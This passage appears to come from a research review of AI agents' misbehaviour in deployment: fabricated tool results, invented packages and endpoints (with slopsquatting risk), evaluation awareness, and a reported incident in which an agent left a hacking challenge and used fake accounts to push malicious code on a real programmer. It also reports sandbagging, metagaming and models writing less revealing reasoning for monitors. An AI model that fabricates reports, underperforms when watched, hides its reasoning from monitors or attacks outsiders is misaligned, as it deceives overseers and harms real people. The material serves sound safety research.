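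Part of this improvement could not be real. The monitor judged the models mainly by their private reasoning, and OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in it. A model that fabricates just as often but reasons about it less openly would be flagged less. Fabricated tool results are easier to catch without the reasoning than most other kinds of deception, because an investigator can compare the agent's report with the tool's log. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the models' reasoning from their grader, its estimates became only slightly less accurate on average across all kinds of misalignment, but its estimates for concealed uncertainty became about three times worse.

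Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave both models a simulated research task that involved labeling data. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. When the instructions explained the harm inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified labels in none of 20,000 runs. The earlier rate would have produced about 34 runs with false labels, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Astra could evidently do the task honestly, so the false labels weren't due to a lack of ability. But the result doesn't show whether the extra instructions made Astra more careful or made it suspect a test. Apollo found that Astra often mentioned being tested, and doesn't regard the low rates as substantial evidence of how Astra behaves otherwise.

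### Experiments that changed the training

Two experiments from earlier sections come closer to identifying a cause because the researchers controlled the training. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, a chatbot learned to report failed bookings as successful. This is the simplest example of the unchecked-reward explanation, since the false report got the same approval as a real booking and an honest report of the failure got less.

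Every training task in Lv and colleagues' Beijing sandbox had a solution. The agent trained by imitation almost stopped admitting that a task was impossible, and the agent trained by reinforcement learning often made up an answer when a tool failed.

Both reinforcement learning and imitation can make an agent less honest about its tools, so fabricated results in a deployed agent don't by themselves show that reinforcement learning caused them. The imitating agent was never rewarded for deceiving anyone. It was trained on thousands of examples in which the tool worked and the answer followed, and it continued that pattern when the tool didn't work.

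Lv and colleagues almost eliminated fabricated tool results by adding failed tools and impossible tasks to the examples the agent learned to imitate. They kept the model and training method the same, so the lack of failures in the original examples is a convincing explanation for the fabrication.

### Four requirements for blaming training

To trace a fabricated result in a released agent to its training, an investigator needs four things.

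- *A known flaw.* Somebody has to identify what the training rewarded or left out, such as a grader that couldn't see whether a tool had run. Otherwise "training caused it" only means that the model wasn't born with the habit.
- *A rise during training.* The behavior should become more common while the flaw is active. If it was just as common beforehand, the model probably picked it up from human text.
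- *A run without the flaw.* The same training with the flaw removed should produce less of the behavior. Many habits grow during training for unrelated reasons, for example because the model starts to use tools more.
- *The same behavior in production.* Real users have to encounter the habit itself, and not just a related kind of dishonesty.

The table scores the cases on what each study reports.

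| Case | Known flaw | Rise during training | Run without the flaw | Same behavior in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | Implied, not described | Appeared in GPT-5.1, no measurements within training | No | Yes |
| Invented tool results in GPT-5.4 | No | No measurements | No | Yes |
| False claims in the AI Village | No | No measurements | No | Yes, in a public experiment |
| False booking reports | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
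| Unadmitted tool failures in the Beijing sandbox | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The booking experiment scores only "partly" on including a run without the flaw because the researchers filtered the training data instead of letting the simulated user see the error.

The Beijing sandbox meets three requirements, but it measures whether agents admit failure, which isn't quite the same as whether they fabricate results. An agent that doesn't admit failure may have invented a result, given a vague answer, or kept calling the broken tool. The follow-up used live mapping data, but no customers used those agents, so it doesn't supply the missing evidence from production.

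Calculator hacking was far less common in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-5.1, but comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the suspected reward because the two models differed in more than one respect. The rate also rose again in GPT-5.4. A convincing test would repeat the relevant part of GPT-5.1's training with only the suspected reward changed.

Measuring the rise during training would take much less work. Developers normally save copies of a model during training, and OpenAI could have each saved copy of GPT-5.1 answer the same WildChat conversations. OpenAI has already made a similar measurement for GPT-6 Astra, tracking how often the model reasoned about its graders and monitors during training. It found a slight increase that varied with the training data.

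## Why do coding agents still call packages, endpoints and parameters that do not exist?

Coding agents invent packages, endpoints and parameters mainly because they rely on memory for names they should look up. A model can pick up this habit from pretraining alone, when it learns to continue text written by people. Later training can make it worse, but the evidence doesn't show that flawed simulators are responsible.

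### From an invented name to an installed package

Suppose a user asks an agent to add up the invoices in a folder. The agent tries to install "invoice-totals," a plausible package name that it made up. The install command goes to a public registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript.

If nobody has registered the invented name, the registry returns a "not found" error and the agent can choose another package. Otherwise, the install succeeds and may run whatever code the package contains. Attackers can register names that models tend to invent and put hostile code in the packages, an attack called slopsquatting. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can register a package and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

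When an agent tries to install a package that doesn't exist, the registry rejects the request. If an attacker registers that package name a few months later, the same mistake could install hostile code, even if the agent hasn't changed.

### How often models invent packages

The usual baseline is a study by Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in which 16 models wrote 576,000 pieces of code. Of the packages the models recommended, 19.7% didn't exist, and the invented packages had 205,474 distinct names (summarized in *PackMonitor*, Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

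Churilov put the same programming questions to five newer models in April 2026 and later checked the package names against the live registries.

| Model | Invented share of packages mentioned | Replies with an invented package | Replies without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.1% |
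| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.5% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate in one column and the lowest in another because it often gave no usable code, and a reply without code can't contain an invented package.

Most of the fall from 19.7% to between 3.6% and 5.0% comes from the choice of models. The earlier study included many open models, which averaged 21.7%. Its commercial models averaged 5.2%, with the best, GPT-4 Turbo, at 3.59%. So the commercial models in the newer study were no better than the best one from 2024, and an open model had caught up with them. The newer study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, and it ran GPT-5.4-mini with minimal reasoning. The models also answered once, without tools, so an agent that can search the package registry might do much better.

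Error rates depend heavily on the questions. In the same study, questions written by language models led to errors roughly twice as often as questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui, 2026) found almost no invented imports when six models did ordinary Python tasks with well-known libraries, and had to add requests for obscure or made-up libraries to get enough errors to study.

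Invented packages are also easy to miscount, because a Python package can have one name for installing and another for importing. For example, programs import "opencv-python" as "cv2." Churilov's earlier versions counted many such imports as invented packages. Correcting this and smaller errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

All five models invented 104 of the same names, and 54 of these were one character away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and posts, in which people often refer to packages informally. This is some evidence that pretraining is the cause, since four companies are unlikely to have built the same 104 errors into their training environments. But on average, two models shared only 22% of their combined invented names.

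### Who registers the invented names?

People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented package names within about six months. One package contained malware, which npm removed. Two were empty, and one of these openly reserved the name. Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22, so it isn't clear how many were attacks, precautions by security researchers or ordinary projects that happened to use the same name.

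Churilov's list of package names that all the models had invented was public by mistake from April to November 2026, which made it possible to test whether publishing such names encourages people to register them. In the main comparison, people registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had been used for malware before the study began, even though the registries had removed those packages.

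### Endpoints, parameters and addresses

A program that uses a web service has to name the right endpoint, which is the address and type of request for a particular operation, and the right parameters. Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, tested 24 open models on 395 tasks, one for each endpoint of Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. They took a second set of tasks from real programs that use 11 services. These are averages for the models that produced working code:

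| | One task per endpoint | Tasks from real programs |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to an endpoint that doesn't exist | 31% | 29% |
| Calls with an invented parameter, when given the right endpoint | 39% | 20% |
| Calls that were entirely correct, without help | 13% | 47% |

The counts of invented names include misspellings. Real programs mostly use popular endpoints, which probably appear often in the models' pretraining data. The tasks covering every endpoint include many obscure ones, and the models got far fewer of those calls right. GPT-4o, tested separately, got 58% of them entirely right. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, so current agents probably make fewer errors.

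Interfaces also change after a model's training data ends. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues, 2025) studied code generation in Terraform, a language for describing cloud servers, storage and networks. In code for Amazon's cloud, the model invented some arguments and omitted others that had become compulsory since its training. Without added information, it succeeded on 27.1% of 458 tasks. Giving it structured information about the current configuration options raised this to 62.6%. The researchers checked the code on an emulator of Amazon's services, so the real services might reject some configurations that passed.

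Repository addresses provide the clearest evidence that missing knowledge causes these errors. An address on GitHub, where programmers share code, contains the owner's name and the project's name, but users often know only the project's. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (*Beware of Agentic Botnets*, 2026) asked six models for the addresses of 15 projects, 100 times each. The models named the wrong owner 0.9% of the time for five famous projects from 2013 to 2018, and 92.4% of the time for ten popular projects from 2025. The older projects were also much better known, but a model gave the correct owner only if the project predated the model's training cutoff, which suggests that the models learned the owners' names during pretraining.

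Looking up the address largely solves the problem. In Cursor CLI, a commercial coding agent, 93.4% of addresses were right when the agent searched the web first, compared with 0.9% when it didn't. The agent chose when to search rather than being randomly assigned to, but such a large difference is hard to explain unless searching helped.

Models differed greatly in how often they searched. For the recent projects, Claude Opus 4.5 searched in 73% of runs and gave no wrong addresses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched in 31% and was wrong 71.5% of the time. The wording of the request also affected how often models searched. For one project, Sonnet never searched when told to clone (download) the repository, but searched in 80% of runs when asked to print the command for doing so. Gemini 3 Flash instead searched more when told to clone the repository (95% of runs) than when asked to print the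 command (10%).

A model's training data can't cover a project that appeared after its training. Whether the model searches for information about the project is a matter of habit, which training in a simulated environment could plausibly affect.

### Hallucinated tool calls in complete runs

An agent can also be wrong about the files and software on the computer it is using. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, count any action as a hallucinated tool call if it relies on something that is false just before the action runs. Write φ(a) for everything that action a takes for granted and s for the state of the workspace. Then

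H(a, s) = {p in φ(a) : p is false in s}

and the call is hallucinated if H(a, s) contains anything. For example, a command to run "reproduce.py" takes for granted that this file is in the current folder.

This definition is much broader than package hallucination, since even a real package counts if it isn't installed on that computer. Unavailable imports and packages made up about 24% of the hallucinated calls, while wrong file paths in editing commands made up 36%.

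Shan and colleagues examined 4,398 runs in which SWE-agent, an open coding agent, tried to fix bugs in Python projects. The agent made at least one hallucinated call in 43.9% of all runs, including 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones. The overall rate would have been about 39% with equal numbers of failed and successful runs, but 81% of the selected runs had failed.

Hallucinated calls appeared in 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones, but failed runs were also longer, which gave the agent more opportunities to make them. The published totals work out to an average of 30 actions per failed run and 16 per successful run. If every action were equally likely to be a hallucinated call, a probability of about 2.4% per action would produce the 32.3% observed in successful runs. At the same rate, 52% of 30-action runs would contain at least one, which is more than the 46.6%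 observed. Run length could therefore explain the whole difference, so the difference doesn't show that hallucinated calls cause failure.

But length is not an independent cause, because hallucinated calls themselves lengthen runs. Recovering from one took a median of three steps. Harder bugs could also cause both long runs and more errors, but the difference remained among bugs that the agent fixed in only some runs.

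An experiment provides better evidence about cause. The researchers replayed 79 runs with a newer model, Qwen3.8, up to a hallucinated call, then either let the call go ahead or replaced it with a warning. The agent solved 48 of the 79 tasks either way, but the warnings reduced the time by 15.8% and the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes) by 11.8%. This suggests that hallucinated calls mostly waste effort. But the agent learned of its mistake in both versions, at different times, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without the mistake.

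The 4,398 runs come from a collection published in 2024. Among 475 newer runs, an automatic detector found a hallucinated call worth blocking in 79, or 17%. The detector misses some cases, so this rate isn't directly comparable with 43.9%, but newer agents may well make fewer of these errors.

### Does the training environment add to the problem?

Pretraining alone can produce invented names. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) show that further training can make similar errors more common in tool use. They tested three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter model on questions that it could answer only with a particular tool, such as the current time in a town, and didn't provide that tool. They measured how often each version invented a tool or misused an irrelevant one.

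| Training | Error rate with no tools available | Error rate with only an irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, no written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, reasoning before each call | 90.2% | 100% |

The two trained versions had the same data, rewards and settings. Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is tied to reasoning more than to reinforcement learning in general. But the reasoning version also improved much more at its training task, so part of the increase might come from how much training changed the model.

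Errors also increased when the researchers trained the model only on school mathematics problems. That training involved no tools, so an overly permissive simulated service can't explain the increase. The study meets two of the previous section's four requirements for blaming training, because it shows a rise during training and includes a useful comparison. It doesn't identify a flaw in the environment or involve real users.

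A training environment for coding agents could encourage invented names in at least three ways.

| Feature of the training environment | What an agent could learn | What to count afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No network access | Looking up a name never helps | Searches before installing a package |
| All necessary packages already installed | Imports always work | Imports that fail on a new computer |
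| A simulated registry or service that accepts any name | Invented names work as well as real ones | Packages, endpoints and parameters that don't exist |

Only the last of these directly rewards invented names, so it is the closest to a simulator exploit. Without network access, real and invented packages both fail to install, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer real ones. But the agent might learn to avoid installing anything, which would lead to fewer invented packages.

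None of the studies in this section varied these features. A suitable experiment would train copies of one model on the same tasks, changing only the environment. One copy would train with a faithful registry that rejects unknown names, and each of the others would train in an environment with one of the flaws. The researchers would then test every copy, and the untrained model, on the same new computer with a working registry.

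Researchers would also need to measure the share of packages that are invented, not only the number invented per task. Otherwise, an agent that learned to install twice as many packages would seem less accurate, even if its error rate per package was unchanged.

### Which remedies work?

The measured effects below come from different models and tasks, so they don't amount to a ranking.

| Remedy | Tested on | Effect |
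|---|---|---|
| Error message after the call fails | Coding-agent runs (Shan and colleagues) | 70% of episodes ended in a successful retry |
| Warning before the call runs | Hallucinated calls from four coding agents (Shan and colleagues) | 95 of 100 calls corrected |
| Web search | Repository addresses (Spira and colleagues) | 93.4% correct with a search, 0.9% without |
| Documentation in the prompt | Web services (Maninger and colleagues) | 82% fewer invented endpoints with one task per endpoint, 10% fewer in tasks from real programs |
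| Configuration information in the prompt | Terraform (Nekrasov and colleagues) | Success rose from 27.1% to 62.6% |
| Output limited to documented names | Web services (Maninger and colleagues) | No invented endpoints or parameters |
| Output limited to real packages | Install commands (Liu and colleagues) | No invented packages |

Feedback seems to work best when it identifies the mistake. StateMirror's automatic check typically takes 1.5 milliseconds and identifies the missing file, package or symbol for the agent. It raises few false alarms but missed 28% of hallucinated calls in the main test. Asking a model again is much less effective. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave a small Llama model 300 coding requests, about a third designed to provoke hallucinations. The model needed another attempt on 114 requests, and retrying with more randomness fixed only 28 of those. A larger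 Llama model then tried 85 of the remaining cases and fixed 14.

Documentation can introduce new errors. When Maninger and colleagues added descriptions of endpoints to the prompt, models often included optional parameters that the task didn't need. For example, the models frequently used a parameter that makes Asana's replies easier for people to read, which appeared in every description. When the models already had the right endpoint, the documentation led them to invent fewer parameters but didn't make their calls more accurate on average.

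Limiting the output is the only remedy here that guarantees no invented names. PackMonitor does this while the model is writing an install command. It uses a list of 706,618 packages on PyPI and blocks any token that can't lead to a name on the list. If p(v) is the model's probability for token v, the new probability is

p′(v) = p(v) / (sum of p over all allowed tokens)

for an allowed token, and zero for any other.

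In one test, 8.4% of the packages recommended by DeepSeek-Coder, a small model from 2023, didn't exist. Adding retrieved package names to the prompt reduced this to 5.8%, asking the model to check its own answer reduced it to 7.6%, and PackMonitor reduced it to zero. On another set of questions, fine-tuning on examples without invented packages reduced the rate from 16.1% to 2.7%. But the fine-tuned model solved 45.7% of a standard set of programming problems, down from 72.6%. PackMonitor didn't change the score on those problems, but it made responses take 7% to 28% longer, depending on the model.

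Restricting an agent to packages that exist doesn't ensure that it picks the right one. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to a token that leads to an invented name, and 0.2 and 0.1 to two that lead to real packages. Blocking the invented name raises the others to about 0.67 and 0.33. The agent will then install a package to which the model had given a low probability, and the user won't see the error that would have revealed the problem. Liu and colleagues measured whether the packages existed, not whether they suited the task. For web services, open models limited to documented endpoints and parameters still got only 28% of calls entirely right on average when they had to choose the endpoint themselves.

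PackMonitor's tests covered five small models and Python install commands in chat replies, so its effect on complete coding-agent runs is unknown. Limiting output also requires control over how the model generates text. Users of closed commercial models often don't have that control, but they can still check package names before running a command.

Once an attacker registers an invented name, the package exists, so neither a registry check nor PackMonitor's list helps. Hillah and colleagues tried to catch such packages by looking for recent registrations with little information about the author. This flagged ten pieces of code that a registry check had passed. All ten were flagged because of two packages, neither of which they showed to be malicious. In Raj and Sahu's tests, half of the 179 warnings concerned packages that did exist, but some of those were confusions between import and install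 names. It is safer for a company to limit agents to packages it has already reviewed, so that newly registered names stay blocked until somebody approves them.

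## Do agents behave differently when they take the user or service to be real?

Some language models seem to behave better when they suspect a test, while others ignore clear evidence that real people are involved. The main studies count misconduct in general and don't track habits learned from simulated users, so they can't show which simulator exploits depend on whether an agent takes the user or service to be real. They do show that a model's statements about being tested predict its behavior poorly.

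### Three patterns in the data

As the first section explained, a habit can disappear in deployment because its trigger is absent. With a capable model, the trigger could be the agent's judgment that a customer is simulated. The agent would then drop the habit if it recognized real customers as real, but would keep any habit that doesn't depend on signs of simulation. An agent could also suppress a habit whenever it suspects a test, so that the habit appears only in deployment.

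| Habit | Obvious simulation | Simulation the agent can't recognize | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on signs of simulation | Common | Rare | Rare |
| Ignores such signs | Common | Common | Common |
| Suppressed during tests | Rare | Common | Common |

Comparing only the first and last columns can mislead, because real customers differ from simulated ones in many other ways. The cleanest experiment would keep the customer's messages the same and change only the signs that the conversation is a test.

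Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, right or wrong, that it is being tested. If q is the share of conversations that an agent takes to be tests, the overall rate of a habit is

rate = q · r_test + (1 − q) · r_real

where r_test is its rate in conversations that the agent takes to be tests, and r_real is its rate in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that r_test is 1% and r_real is 10%. A test that the agent always recognizes will give a rate of 1%. In production, if the agent mistakes 5% of conversations for tests, the rate will be 9.55%.

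### Replaying real conversations with a new model

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation tries to make q the same before release as after it, by testing new models on real conversations. Earlier sections used its results for false reports about tools. The method, as Williams and colleagues describe it, has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message.
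2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Have a grader model count each known kind. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The 1.3 million conversations mentioned earlier came from four releases. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although it revised them after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

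Williams and colleagues also tested whether the replays could predict if a problem would become more or less common. They compared the replays with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before and cover only forbidden content, such as harassment. In 13 cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and the existing tests in 7 (54%). The replays' one wrong prediction was for sexual content, which rose by two thirds with GPT-5.2 instead of falling. Across all the kinds of misbehavior tracked, including deception, the replays correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

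For GPT-5.4, forecasts from the replays were no better on average than assuming each rate would stay the same as with the previous model. The replays came closer in 11 of 20 categories, including 8 of the 11 that changed most. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviors that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

The replays were hard to distinguish from real use. Williams and colleagues gave conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each was ordinary use or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for anything about oversight or about being tested for alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend).

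| Source of the conversation | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Artificial tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Artificial tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a test of fixing bugs | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

The first figure was between 98.9% and 100% for every artificial test in the study. The classifier relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Many of its mistakes on real conversations involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

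A match between replayed and real rates is therefore decent evidence that a chat model isn't hiding a behavior during the replay. But each replay ends after one reply, so no user reacts to what the new model wrote. If an agent tends to ask customers three times to buy something, a replay would show this only if the recorded conversation already contained two refusals. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but the experiments covered OpenAI's list of behaviors, which doesn't include pressuring customers to buy.

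The table of patterns needs careful use because a technical mismatch can apparently produce the same pattern as deliberate restraint. The largest error, the forecast for GPT-5.4's calculator hacking, is an example. The behavior was far more common in production than in the replays, more likely because of the difference in software mentioned earlier than because the model suppressed a habit during tests. To check, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from its own deployment, so that the users' requests matched, and the largest errors remained. Without the differences in software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

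### Why tool replies were harder to imitate

A chat reply needs only the conversation so far, but a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls whose results depend on files, running services and the time of day. The researchers usually can't recreate all of that. They also can't let an unreleased model use the real systems, because it might delete something or leak data, which is the kind of harm the test is supposed to predict.

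Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' replies. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to its coding agent, and provided four kinds of information:

- *The original run.* If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, it can get the same reply. This also reproduces failures such as lost connections, which matter because unexpected failures often lead to misbehavior.
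- *The code as it was at the time.* The simulator can run many commands on a copy and return the real output.
- *A database of past calls and replies.* These examples show what a particular tool's replies look like.
- *Read-only access to online services.* The simulator can look up what a call would probably have returned, without changing anything.

To measure realism, the researchers showed another model two endings to the same task, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this information and 49.5% when it had all four kinds, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with the full simulator, it also misbehaved at rates close to the real ones.

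GPT-5.4 was both the simulator and the judge, so a different judge might notice flaws that this one missed. The original run is also less useful to the simulator when the new agent takes a different path. This is a particular problem for finding exploits, because an agent with a new bad behavior will make calls that its predecessor never made, and the simulator must invent more of the replies.

### An agent that attacked a real person

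In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge on a simulated network. The agent also had access to the real internet. It left the challenge and tried to get malicious code into a real programmer's project, creating fake accounts to pressure the programmer to accept it. It called the people it targeted "personas." AISI (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm.

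*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the obvious explanation that the agent would have stopped if it had known the programmer was real. During long tasks, software condenses an agent's earlier work into a summary from which the agent continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the programmer was a real person unconnected with the challenge, or that the internet was real. They then let the agent continue for up to 50 turns, with a language model imitating its tools. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

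With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was outside the challenge and would do real harm. Yet its attack rate didn't fall. With all 16 additions, it continued in every one of 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing.)

When the researchers also added a section telling the agent not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs, so it had not simply ignored the summary. The explicit instruction changed its behavior much more than the facts about who would be hurt did.

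This is close to the second pattern in the table. The agent carried out the attack against a real target and again in a simulation, whether or not it had information that the target was real. But the simulated replays began after the agent had committed to the attack, so they don't show how often it would start one. In the original tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Both organizations' accounts describe tests with Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking turned off, so the rates don't apply to ordinary customers.

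Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favored reasoning that let the model finish its task, whether or not the reasoning was sound. They call their evidence indirect because they had no access to the training records.

### Better behavior or better detection of tests?

The researchers then gave eight models 100 invented, fully simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 never did.

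That looks like a large improvement in training, but the newer Claude models also raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Their good behavior might therefore be the third pattern, a habit suppressed during tests. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently credit better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains the change.

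Recognizing a simulation can also bias the results in the other direction, because an agent that believes nothing is real may see no reason for restraint. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated. All of its attacks could have come from those runs, so the published rates are weak evidence of how it would treat a real programmer. Mythos 5 stated this in fewer than 10% of runs, far too few to account for its attacks. It often considered whether a site such as GitHub was a replica, but more often stated that the sites were real.

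Behavior that appears only when a model believes it is in a simulation could still do damage in deployment, because models sometimes mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe, so such incidents appear to be rare.

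Järviniemi and colleagues also cite an OpenAI report that found signs of models believing they were in a simulation in 0.76% of the company's internal deployment traffic. At that rate, if an agent showed a habit in half of the tasks it took to be simulated and in no others, the habit would still appear in about one in 260 real tasks.

### How reasoning about tests grows during training

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026), part of OpenAI's work with Apollo Research, examines where this kind of reasoning comes from. Metagaming here means reasoning about how somebody outside the scenario might score or monitor the model, for example whether hidden tests will run on its code.

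The study follows o3 through a stage of reinforcement learning, before any safety training, that rewarded it for solving tasks. On artificial alignment tests, the share of runs in which o3's reasoning mentioned alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained none. That share stayed at zero on ability tests. Metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

Metagaming also increased in a test where the amount of reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. OpenAI suggests that thinking about how a task is scored is useful in many training environments, so reinforcement learning tends to encourage it. If so, the training that produces simulator exploits could also make agents better at distinguishing a simulator from real use. The study didn't test this with simulated customers. It followed only one model in detail, though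 OpenAI reports similar increases in newer training runs.

Reasoning more about oversight didn't necessarily change how o3 behaved. In one test, the model fills in a private survey and then has to give a copy to a safety board, which will deny it upgrades if it seems to want too much power. During training, o3 mentioned oversight more often in its reasoning, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it started.

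Later training, between the end of this stage and o3's release, had mixed effects. In a test that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of runs, and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In another test, where a high score would supposedly prevent the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%.

### Stated beliefs and actual causes

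Developers often read a model's reasoning to decide whether a test result is believable. They may be wrong to discount a result because the reasoning mentions a test, or to assume that the model behaved naturally because it doesn't.

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it. GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-Bench run as a test when asked, but its reasoning during those runs never mentioned an alignment test. Many of the runs included reasoning about oversight, which a search for mentions of alignment tests can miss. A model can also recognize a bug-fixing test and still fix the bug in its usual way.

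The fall in o3's metagaming on the records test could mean that the model had become honest for better reasons, or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about being watched. OpenAI says it can't yet distinguish the two.

An agent's stated belief that it is in a simulation can also be an excuse for its behavior. Mythos 5 argued that the programmer must be simulated because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many real projects contain these too. It also treated dates in 2026 as signs of a simulation, although it was released that year. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas ordinary confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction. Mythos 5 also stated this conclusion more often as the task went on, without gaining better evidence for it.

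OpenAI found a similar effect of incentives in the test where a high score would prevent the model's release. In that test, o3's reasoning about evaluation increased during training. The increase disappeared in a second version, where a low score would prevent release. The model knew in both versions that it was being evaluated, so the amount of this reasoning depended partly on what it could gain by underperforming.

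These statements have some value as evidence. OpenAI cites earlier experiments in which o3's remarks about being tested affected how often it misbehaved. Showing such an effect requires changing what the model has reason to believe and counting what it does, as AISI did with the summaries. Reading the model's reasoning can suggest which belief to change.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model states that nothing is real. So if an agent exploits a simulator by pressuring a simulated customer, its remark that the customer is only a program shouldn't excuse the behavior, because it might make the same remark about a real person.

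## Does training on live users remove the habits?

Training on live users can probably remove habits that quickly annoy people, but it has also taught models new ones. None of the studies below measures how often a simulator-learned habit occurs before and after live training, so the answer has to be inferred from the kinds of behavior that live training rewards.

A released model's weights normally stay fixed, so a user's complaint only adds to the text the model reads. The model may behave better for the rest of that conversation, but the next user gets the same habit. Some products also save notes between conversations. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li et al., 2026) describes adapting an agent's memories or skills while keeping its weights fixed as a common approach. Such notes can suppress a habit, but the habit stays in the model unless developers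 retrain it.

### Correction within a conversation

Agents usually correct a bad tool call if an error exposes it immediately. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) made tool calls fail mid-task for five OpenAI models, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. When the call itself was at fault, such as when it had a missing field or used the wrong tool, the models recovered in 80% to 98% of cases, even if the error message was only "Operation failed."

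The models were less reliable when the fault lay elsewhere, and the wording of the message mattered more. When a service had logged them out, they recovered 82% of the time if the message gave the cause, but 45% if it also told them to run a terminal command, which they couldn't do. GPT-6 Astra's recovery rate fell from 75% to 6%, although it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

An error can make very small models more likely to repeat the failed call. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested six models with at most 1.7 billion parameters. The probability of repeating a failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54 once the transcript contained the call and its error message, mostly because the models copied text they had just seen. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested larger open models, restating the error in a new user message with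 advice on what to do next. This raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second test, which included silently corrupted results.

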